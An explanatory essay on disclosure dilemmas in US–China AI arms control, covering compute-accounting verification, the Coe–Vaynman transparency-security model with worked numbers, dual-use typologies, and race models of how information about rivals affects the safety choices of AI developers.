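# Disclosure dilemmas in AI arms control: how revealing capabilities to a rival can weaken security

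## What a state reveals about its AI, and how a rival can use it

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. A state that wants its rival to believe it is complying has to reveal something about what it has, and the rival may use that information to copy a capability, defeat it or attack it. Negotiators have faced this disclosure problem with warships, missiles and nuclear tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises it in a new form, and the 2026 talks between the United States and China have made it a practical matter.

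### One data centre

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a hypothetical agreement between Washington and Beijing. Each side must declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. One side then has to show that a particular data centre full of AI chips carried out no undeclared run above that threshold.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a verification method they call compute accounting. Compute means the chips and processing time used to train or run AI models. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, for instance by rerunning some of the listed jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place.

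A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours over thirty days. If the smallest forbidden run needs 1 million, a figure used here only for illustration, the operator must account for more than 6.2 million chip-hours, about 86 per cent of the total, to rule one out. If the armed forces use a fifth of the chips, their 1.44 million chip-hours could hide a forbidden run, so the operator cannot leave them out. In checking for a forbidden run, the inspector therefore also learns how many chips the centre has, how much of its work is military and perhaps which programmes use it. Daley adds that a monitor could learn how quickly the state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

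Verification means judging from evidence whether a state keeps an agreement, and monitoring means collecting that evidence. Unilateral monitoring needs no help from the other side and relies on satellites, intercepts, spies and open sources. Treaty drafters call its technical part "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring is monitoring that the inspected state allows or assists, such as on-site inspection, data exchange or sensors. Collateral information is whatever the monitor learns beyond whether the state is complying. The transparency-security trade-off is the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and hiding enough to stay safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman named it and built a formal model of it.

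Unilateral monitoring would avoid most of the difficulty, since it gives the rival nothing that it could not already collect, but for AI it probably does not reveal enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts and suppliers' records as aids to finding hidden data centres. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image gives the rough scale of a centre and other sources may give its approximate hardware, while the same hardware can run very different computations. The monitor needs the host's cooperation to know which ones it ran.

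Once a monitor is inside, the host has limited control over what the monitor learns. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives the example of a human inspector. The host can choose the route and length of the visit and confiscate the notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from turning his head or find out what he remembers. A mounted camera with a fixed resolution and line of sight is easier to accept, but to prove that an instrument records only what it should, its owner may have to explain how it works and so give away some of its own technology. Hosts had reason to worry about spying, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly tolerated.

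### The kinds of information

"Disclosing AI" can mean anything from issuing a press release to handing over a file. Proposals for inspecting military AI, such as the one in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, cover model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country hands over everything. The table lists a wider range of things a state might show and how a rival could use each.

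| What the state discloses | Example | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a capability | A demonstration that a model can find unknown flaws in software | Proof that the thing is possible, and a reason to pay for it |
| Level of performance | Test scores, error rates | A measure of the gap between the two sides; sometimes the exposure of a bluff |
| Method of production | Training code, data, the order of experiments | A recipe, and the savings from skipping failed attempts |
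| Model weights | The file itself | The capability, ready to run, and a copy to search for flaws in private |
| Compute | Chip counts, network layout, outage records | An estimate of how much the state can build, how fast, and what would hold it up |
| Place of deployment | Addresses of data centres, units that use a model | Targets, and a picture of which operations depend on AI |
| Failures | Inputs that fool the model, conditions in which it breaks down | Ways to evade or deceive it |

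Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of several kinds. A state trying to deter a rival can therefore reveal only the information at the top of the table. Arms control often requires a state to prove that it lacks a capability, which leads inspectors to seek information lower in the table, about methods and compute.

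Disclosing model weights is especially hard to undo. A host can make an inspector leave the site, but once someone has copied the weights, nobody can easily show that all the copies are gone.

A state also cannot safely judge each item alone. Daley notes that a series of bare totals may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can combine the series with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and scientific publications. The rival can also store the data and reanalyze it years later with better tools. Daley presents this as a danger to plan for and does not measure it, but it explains why a cautious host would assume the worst case when deciding how much access to allow.

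### Four routes to harm

The most familiar risk is that a rival copies the model. Suppose a state has an offensive model that breaks into computer networks, and inspectors learn from its training records which data and techniques worked. The rival can then build its own version with fewer failed attempts. If it had the weights, it would not need the records. Even the model's answers may help, because a rival can train a second model on them to reproduce the first one's abilities, which is called distillation. How much time this saves has to be measured. The harm also depends on the capability. If a rival copies a defensive tool that repairs faulty software, the first state loses some chances to break into the rival's systems, but its own networks are no less safe.

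A rival can also build a counter, which may be cheaper than a copy. For example, a defensive system might pick out mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures. If test results show that it misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, the rival can use that netting and needs no AI of its own. Vaynman describes a Cold War precedent from 1979, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and would use them to hide its forces better. Congressional leaders then questioned whether national technical means, which include such satellites, were still good enough to monitor SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed that year.

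A rival can also use what it learns to attack the facilities physically or electronically. Vaynman notes that to verify that a weapon is absent from military bases, a state must learn where the bases are, so the list of inspection sites is also a list of targets. No instrument can solve this problem, because the inspector needs the same information that the inspected state wants to hide. Data centres now raise the same problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and that Iranian state media justified the strike on the one in Bahrain by citing its support for American military and intelligence work. An air-defence network that depends on AI in one such building would be exposed in the same way. But large data centres are hard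 to conceal, and Iran needed no inspection agreement to find these. An inspector would have helped Iran more by identifying which halls did the military work than by giving the address.

Finally, a rival may discover a weakness it had not suspected. Daley gives the example of records of chip availability and outages, which may show how reliable a country's computing base is. An inspector reading such records to check for hidden training might notice that an AI system for sorting radar warnings fails over to the same single backup site each time. Until then, the rival would have had no plan against that site because it did not know the site mattered. This kind of harm is the hardest for the host to estimate beforehand, since the host may not have noticed the weakness either.

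### What disclosure buys

Disclosure also has four benefits, the first of which is deterrence. A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A state that shows it can detect and repel intrusions with AI may persuade others not to attempt them, and it can often do so without revealing how the system works.

A state can instead reassure a rival by showing that it lacks a feared capability or has it under control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the example of West Germany in 1967, during negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials in Bonn worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the benefit outweighed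 the risk because nuclear technology was isolated, so inspectors in a nuclear plant learned little about the rest of German military power, a separation that an AI data centre may not offer.

The warning agreement Daley imagines is more modest, because neither side gives up any capability. Each learns that the other is starting something large early enough to avoid an expensive emergency mobilisation. The weak point, as Daley acknowledges, is that if a lead in AI could become lasting and decisive, the state in front would have little reason to give warning, however much the state behind might want it.

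Proof of compliance also lets rivals strike bargains in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating but each gains by cheating while the other cooperates. Cooperation can last only if each can detect cheating and respond. Without that, states may fail to reach a deal that all of them would prefer to an AI race. Racing costs money, makes each side look more threatening to the other, and may tempt a state to strike before its rival pulls ahead. A state that refuses inspection to protect its secrets therefore takes on risks too.

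### Why AI is harder to inspect than a missile

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes an arrangement, begun during the Cold War, in which thirty American inspectors lived next to the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. For thirteen years, they checked each truck leaving the factory for one banned missile, the SS-20. A missile is large and has to leave by road, but a trained model is software that can leave through a cable, and a second copy costs almost nothing compared with the first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something like an electronic factory gate, a device that taps the traffic in and out of an AI cluster and processes it for later checking. The proposal is a schematic design, not yet a working inspection system like the one at Votkinsk.

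AI is also dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses) to an unusual degree. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two aspects of dual use. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which determines how closely a monitor must look. The second is how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else the monitor will see. They examined twenty-four technologies and found that agreements failed to emerge for almost all those that were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, including cyber weapons and drones. They expect military AI to fall into the same group, and conclude that attempts to control it face insurmountable challenges.

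That forecast is probably too strong. Harack and colleagues object that Vaynman and Volpe did not examine privacy-preserving methods of verification, and they stress that AI depends on physical chips, for which one Dutch company supplies the essential manufacturing machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to levels that nuclear negotiators successfully managed. Counting chips is easier than reading code, but chips are only a proxy for capability. More efficient algorithms can get more capability from the same computation, so a state could respect the limit and still produce the model it was meant to prevent.

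Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that civilian engineers at companies and research organisations develop most AI. Governments would sign an agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would have to open their facilities to inspection, and each has trade secrets to protect from competitors as well as foreign militaries.

### How much harm a disclosure adds

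A disclosure may do little harm if the rival already knows, or can easily learn, what it reveals. Harack and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where a rival's intelligence services have already uncovered everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the inspection does not weaken the host's security. Vaynman makes a similar point about commercial satellites. Naming a base as an inspection site gives away little once anyone can buy a picture of it.

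It is uncertain how close the United States and China are to that limit. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo relates a claim that all the new American AI data centres are open to Chinese spying. This does not show that China has stolen anything from them, however, and Harack and colleagues caution that intelligence about AI programmes will be neither reliable nor equally good on both sides. A rival with partial knowledge may also gain a lot from one more piece of information if it confirms a guess.

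The harm from any disclosure is the difference between what the rival can do after it and what the rival could have done without it, over the period that matters. The location of a very large data centre may help the rival very little if it already knows the location or would soon learn it. The weights of a model that the rival could not match for two years would help it a great deal, while those of a model it was about to equal would help much less, apart from the chance to search them for flaws.

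## A formal model of inspection between rivals

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states arm at great cost when both sides would be better off agreeing not to. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. They model what stops states from allowing such inspections, and measure the harm from disclosure by how much better the rival would do in a conflict.

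### Players and moves

State A monitors and state B may arm. In every period they divide a set of disputed issues, represented as a pie of size 1. Both states value a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is below 1, so the whole series of pies is worth 1/(1 − δ). Each period runs as follows.

1. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the pie.
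2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Both sides learn of a success at once, since B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.
4. If the attempt fails, A may still find out about it at the start of the next period. The probability is τc if B was closed and τo if B was open.

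Conflict here can mean an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a programme of counter-arming, so a race to build AI would count. W is what each state expects to get from conflict. A's W is lowest once B has armed. It is at least as high against an open B as against a closed one, because inspectors may have found targets or weaknesses. For the same reason, B's W is no higher when B is open than when it is closed. Conflict always destroys some value, so the two states' W values add up to less than the pies are worth.

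The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment arms B | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of investment | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects investment by a closed B | 0.1 |
| τo | Chance that A detects investment by an open B | Varies |
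| WA(closed), WB(closed) | Conflict values while B is closed and unarmed | 5 and 3 |
| WA(armed), WB(armed) | Conflict values once B has armed | 1 and 8 |
| WA(open), WB(open) | Conflict values while B is open and unarmed | Depend on τo |

### Without a deal

If there is no agreement, B stays closed and invests whenever it can. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, B stays closed to keep A from learning anything it could use in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. A then has to choose between fighting now and facing a stronger B later.

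In the example, the pies are worth 10 altogether. If A let B arm in peace, B's investments would cost an expected 0.36, leaving 9.64 to share. A would insist on at least 5, since it can get that by fighting. B can expect about 4.79 by investing until it succeeds, even if A offers it nothing in the meantime. These amounts total 9.79, more than the 9.64 available, so A chooses conflict. A ends up with 5 and B with 3, and the conflict destroys the remaining 2, which a deal could save.

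### A deal without inspectors

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B promises not to arm and A promises B a larger share of the pie. A relies on unilateral monitoring. If A catches B investing, both go back to the situation without a deal. By Proposition 2, such a deal is possible if and only if

δ × (λ + τc(1 − λ)) × S ≥ δλ × (WB(armed) − VB) − k

VB is what B gets without a deal, and S is the surplus that the deal saves. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. With probability λ, B becomes armed and gains the difference between its armed value and its no-deal value. That gain is discounted by δ because it arrives one period later, and B loses k by making the attempt.

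The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can reward B's restraint with at most S, because A would leave any deal that gave it less than it could get without one. B loses the reward if A discovers the cheating, either because the attempt succeeds and B is visibly armed (probability λ) or because the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τc(1 − λ)).

In the example, B's temptation is 0.80 and its expected loss is only 0.50, so B would cheat and a closed deal fails. For the deal to hold, A would have to detect investment with a probability of about 0.31, but its own intelligence gives it a probability of only 0.1. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises if B can arm faster or if the new weapons would shift the balance of power further. For instance, a technically proficient state that has promised to own no nuclear weapons needs closer watching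 than one that has promised to own at most a hundred.

### A deal with inspectors

Inspectors raise the chance of detection from τc to τo, but what they see may also help A in a conflict. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for an open deal. One is the inequality above, with τo in place of τc and a different punishment. If A has learned enough to prefer attacking B while B is still open, A will punish cheating by attacking. B's value after being caught is then WB(open) instead of VB, and A's alternative to the deal, which is used to calculate S, becomes WA(open).

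The other condition is new:

1 + δ × WA(open) − k + δ × (λ × WB(armed) + (1 − λ) × VB) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The inequality compares what the two states could get by openly breaking the deal with the total they have to share. A could use what its inspectors have learned and start a conflict in the next period, which is worth δ × WA(open) today. B could expel the inspectors and begin to arm, which would cost k now and bring B its armed value with probability λ, or its no-deal value if the attempt failed. The 1 is the current period's pie, which the two states have already divided by the time B can cheat. If the left-hand side is larger than the total, no division of the pies will keep both states in the deal.

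As B opens up, WA(open) rises, so this condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, sets a maximum level of openness. An open deal needs a level high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough to keep A from using what it sees to attack. If the minimum is above the maximum, any level that is safe for B is too low to deter it from cheating.

Suppose that openness raises A's conflict value by s(τo − 0.1) and lowers B's by the same amount. The factor s measures how much militarily useful information A gains for each increase in its chance of detecting a violation.

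| s | Least openness that deters B | Most openness that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | No limit | Yes |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3.3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | No |

The minimum workable openness rises with s because openness weakens B while it is unarmed, which makes arming more attractive. The maximum falls because less openness is enough to make A prefer attacking. In this example, A's conflict value can rise by about 1.11 before the deal breaks down, whatever s is. The range of workable openness disappears when s reaches about 3.23.

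More inspection can therefore destroy a workable deal. At s = 2, access that guaranteed detection would raise A's conflict value by 1.8, well over the limit. A does not need such access. At an openness of 0.37, B would still have about a 40 per cent chance of arming before A caught it if it cheated in every period, but it does better to comply because cheating puts its reward at risk. A government might find those odds hard to defend at home. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

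An agreement between the United States and China would involve two states that both arm and inspect. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case and find much the same results. A mutual deal becomes impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state, even if the other could open its facilities at little risk.

### A leader who expects a lasting monopoly

According to Corollary 2, if inspection gives A nothing it could use in a conflict, a deal is always possible and never requires perfect detection. Coe and Vaynman add that this holds however strongly B is tempted to cheat, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. They reason that with perfect monitoring, a cheating B would arm just as it would have without a deal, and A would respond just as slowly. Trying a deal therefore leaves neither side worse off, and if it holds, both save the cost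 of arming.

AI is a hard test of this claim. As Daley argued, a state that expects its lead to become lasting and decisive (B in the model) has little reason to accept monitoring.

A bigger prize for arming does not by itself rule out a deal. Suppose B could expect 9.9 of the 10 once armed, and A nothing. If inspection does not weaken security, the chance of detection needed for a deal rises from 0.31 to about 0.54, which is demanding but not impossible. B still has reason to accept a deal because without one, A would start a conflict before B finished arming, and B would get only 3.

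Speed is a more serious problem. With the original prize of 8 but λ raised from 0.2 to 0.5, no deal exists even if A detects every attempt. By the time A learns of an attempt, there is a 50% chance that B has already succeeded, so A does better to fight first. In this example, the corollary fails once λ exceeds about 0.42.

This does not refute the proof, because Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so that λ and k are small and A can notice and react quickly compared with the time B needs to arm. But their verbal claim about swift arming seems stronger than what they prove.

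Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if capability jumped very rapidly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Such a jump could also defeat Corollary 2, because a leader in AI could arm before A had time to respond. But if the jump followed a long project that rivals could see, as Katzke and Futerman expect given the scale required, the rivals would have time to threaten or attack the project before the jump.

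A leader might also doubt that its rival would respond at all. Suppose A's closed conflict value in the original example were 4 instead of 5. A would then do better to tolerate B's arming than to fight, so a deal would save only the 0.36 that B expects to spend on arms. That is too little to stop B from cheating, even with perfect detection. A deal would become possible again if A could notice and react much faster.

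The expectation of monopoly may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If so, a nuclear-armed laggard would keep some bargaining power, and the leading state would gain less than it hoped. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what national leaders believe about the technology. In the model, both states know all the values in the table. In practice, a leading state that overestimates its coming advantage might refuse a deal that is viable in the model.

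### Simplifications, and what would ease the trade-off

Several of the model's other assumptions make deals look easier than they would be. One is that A never receives a false alarm, so B is safe from punishment as long as it complies. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their results, though a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises. With AI, a monitor could plausibly mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one.

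The model also assumes that monitoring costs nothing. Inspectors are usually cheap compared with armies, but a high enough cost could rule out a deal even if inspection revealed no secrets. For example, rerunning training jobs to check an operator's records takes chips away from other work.

In the model, B either arms or does not. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if B could choose how much to arm, but AI gives a cheating state some awkward intermediate options. It could keep each training run just below a threshold, or split one run among several companies or countries, which Daley treats as a separate problem of accounting and attribution.

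Coe and Vaynman argue that a third-party monitor, better sensing technology and more open societies should each ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect B and tell A only whether B was complying, which would bring s close to zero in the example. But A has to trust the third party to report cheating, and B has to trust that A has not infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

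Better sensing technology can raise τc until A no longer needs inspectors. In the example, unilateral detection of 0.31 would be enough. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* warns that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make agreements easier. In the model, a sharper instrument inside B's facilities might raise both τo and s. In Daley's account of how this could happen with AI, a host that fears what an AI system might infer from its records hands over less data. The monitor then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more fearful.

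Open societies are easier to watch from outside, so two open states should find it easier to make a deal than two closed ones. The interests of an open state and a closed state diverge. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage in the Cold War and pressed for inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted them. Something similar could happen with China, though American companies also keep much of their AI work secret.

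### What makes the trade-off severe

The factor s reflects characteristics of the weapon and of the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with one that allows production but bans turning the material into bombs. The production ban requires visits to a small number of large, slow plants. The bomb ban could require visits to many military bases, because a small team can build bombs quickly and pass the work off as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors at those bases would see much more that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The trade-off is also milder if civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on the country, and more severe if the armed forces run the sites.

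Vaynman and Volpe address similar issues by distinguishing two aspects of dual use. One is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military from civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian versions share a development path, how states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other.

Integration depends on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply users can adopt one more unit of it. In the model, low distinguishability would reduce τc and high integration would raise s. Vaynman and Volpe sorted twenty-nine cases by distinguishability and integration, counting some technologies more than once because they changed over time.

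| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Example | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles after about 1970 | Few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology | Intrusive inspection, at tolerable risk |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships | Unilateral monitoring or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

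The dead zone contains only five cases. One of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has major verification problems. The results are also difficult to apply to AI because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies, such as microprocessors, that serve only as components and those, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons. AI resembles these at least as much as it resembles a missile or a warship.

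They say that including such technologies would have made the pattern look stronger, since most are hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and no agreements limit them. But they concede that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. If states came to see large gains in limiting AI, the past lack of agreements would be a poor guide.

### Large computing clusters

A large cluster is easy to recognise from the power supply, cooling and networking that Daley lists. How easily anyone can tell what it is being used for depends on what an agreement limits. If the agreement prohibits military training runs, distinguishability is very low, because the operator can switch from a commercial model to a military one by loading different software. No factory has to be converted, so there is no delay in which A might notice the switch.

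If an agreement limits all training runs above a certain size, inspectors do not have to tell military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a note on the period between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of only military ones. Such a ban would have been easier to monitor from outside, but the vehicles' civilian value would have been lost. Their model does not cover bargains of this kind. For AI the loss of civilian value could be very large, although it would be smaller if only the biggest runs exceeded the threshold.

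Integration is high because, according to Daley, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state could reduce the exposure by moving its secret work to separate buildings, but it would then have to show that no forbidden run was taking place there.

Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be highly distinguishable from civilian AI and not integrated with the economy, which would put it in the most favourable group in the table. This seems plausible for a dedicated government programme at its own sites, but less so if companies build superintelligence by enlarging the models they already sell, on clusters that also serve their customers.

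### Algorithms

Algorithms are harder to inspect safely than clusters on almost every count. They have no size or shape to observe. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that a bystander cannot see AI in use, whereas arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could observe. Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign of a system's military purpose to be hidden in its source code. An inspector who can read the code may be able to copy it or find its flaws, so the access needed for detection also creates the security risk. In the model, τc would be close to zero and s very large. Integration makes this worse, since one algorithm may run in many products and weapons, and a flaw found in one could expose the rest.

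Inspectors of clusters would also miss capability gained through more efficient algorithms, since τo is only the chance of detecting a forbidden investment. Daley notes that they would likewise miss new abilities that an existing reasoning model gains by doing more computation as it answers, with no new training run. A perfect monitor would correctly report that a state was complying even as that state's rival became less secure.

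Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should try to manage how others use AI instead of what AI they possess. A rule against using AI to attack hospitals, for instance, would require no inspection of the model beforehand. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that nobody can respond to a violation until the harm has happened.

In a later chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the same two scholars propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Military and civilian technologies can become easier to tell apart, as they did when the superpowers moved their missiles into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. But the silos served a military purpose, and a state that wanted to cheat would have no such reason to mark a secret military model. The cartel's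 members would still need a way to find unmarked models.

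## Models and studies of when to show or hide a capability

Even when no agreement requires them to accept inspections, governments choose whether to announce a capability, demonstrate it or keep it secret. Research on this choice comes mostly from the study of war and technology races, and it does not support a general rule in favour of either openness or secrecy.

### Why states do not simply tell each other

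In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value. Some division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than war would. One of his answers is that they disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but they have reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by looking strong, which makes a strong state's honest claims hard to believe. A state may also lose a real advantage by revealing it.

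Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 and that war would cost each of them 10. State A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, so it expects 70 from a war and will not settle for less. B does not know about the weapon, expects 40 from a war and will concede at most 60, so they cannot agree. If B knew about the weapon, any division that gave A between 70 and 90 would be at least as good for both as war. But if B can use that knowledge to build a countermeasure that makes the odds even again, A will get between 40 and 60, the same range as if it had never had the weapon.

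Better information would not prevent every war. Fearon also described commitment problems, in which a state fights now because its rival cannot credibly promise to behave well after growing stronger. In the previous section's inspection model, A attacks for this reason even though both sides already know the odds.

### Which secrets a state can afford to show

Some weapons work only while the enemy does not know about them. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (Winter 2019/20). A state that reveals one may help its rival find a way to counter it, but hiding it leaves the rival "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", and the weapon brings no political advantage in peacetime.

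Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such weapons. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, cites Robert Axelrod's view that a new technology is most valuable as a wartime surprise. Green and Long reply that a rivalry may last for decades without a war, and a state gains nothing from a surprise it never uses. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have another way to achieve the same effect and if the rival would struggle to counter it. A state with a substitute loses less by revealing the capability, and its political gain lasts if the rival cannot respond.

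The two conditions can conflict. A state may have only one system of a certain kind, which is a reason to hide it, while its rival has no obvious counter, which is a reason to show it. Others may also copy what they see, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence* as technological diffusion.

States can also show part of a capability. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken studies the different ways the United States revealed information about the B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft and the Homing Overlay Experiments, a series of missile-defence tests. For AI, it is often more useful to ask which part to show than whether to show anything.

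If an AI tool for breaking into computer networks relies on a few flaws that the rival has not found, its owner should hide it, because a demonstration could lead the rival to repair the software and ruin the tool. But if the tool can keep finding new flaws, its owner could use one up in a demonstration and the tool would still work. The demonstration would prove the ability without exposing the method, though it would also give the rival a reason to search its own software with AI. The owner's gain then depends on how quickly the rival can repair the flaws it finds.

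An AI missile-defence system must be at least partly public to discourage an attack. A rival can counter it in ways such as firing more missiles or using decoys, but to design good decoys the rival needs to know how the system tells them from warheads. The owner therefore has reason to publish successful interceptions and hide failures and the features the software looks for. Even so, a convincing display could backfire, because a rival that relies on its missiles to deter a nuclear attack may respond by building more of them.

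A very large reserve of compute is hardly a clandestine capability, since it runs just as well if the rival knows about it and the buildings are hard to hide. Because the buildings are visible, a government would also find it difficult to bluff about its total compute, so the total is one of the more credible things it could announce. Only the details that would help an attacker are worth keeping secret.

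### Racing without knowing who is ahead

Disclosure can also cause harm without revealing a method or a target. If two competitors are racing to build a dangerous technology, learning of the other's progress may change how carefully each one works. If they become less careful, they may cause an accident that hurts everyone.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

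A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster when each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. Their formulas give these results for two teams.

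| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the upper row, learning the rival's position raises the average risk. A team that knows only its own capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, because it will probably win anyway. If it then learns that its rival is at 1.5, it has to cut its safety to 0.3 to be sure of staying ahead, and the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 70 per cent. If it learns instead that the rival is at 0.6, it can choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero. Bad news raises the risk more than good news lowers it because a team this strong was already being careful.

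In the lower row, the same knowledge reduces the average risk. Skill matters little, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third when it cannot see its rival's capability. A team that sees a wide gap can be much more careful.

In this model, with two teams and maximum enmity, seeing the rival's position never lowers the average risk. When enmity (e) is 0.5, it lowers the risk if µ, the importance of skill, is below about 1.67 and raises the risk if µ is higher. When skill matters a great deal, a team that cannot see its rival takes large risks only if it is weak, and it then wins only if the other team is even weaker, which is unlikely. Teams that can see each other take large risks whenever they are close in skill, which is more common.

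In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the situation is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. They thought AI researchers were then close to that position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement, a drawback their model leaves out.

### When luck matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds a parameter, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

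They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is then more likely to bring victory. Knowing the rival's position increases the danger only if the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, this happens once decisiveness (m) passes 6. Below that, openness about positions is safer than secrecy, because two close rivals who know each other's positions still have little to gain from sacrificing safety.

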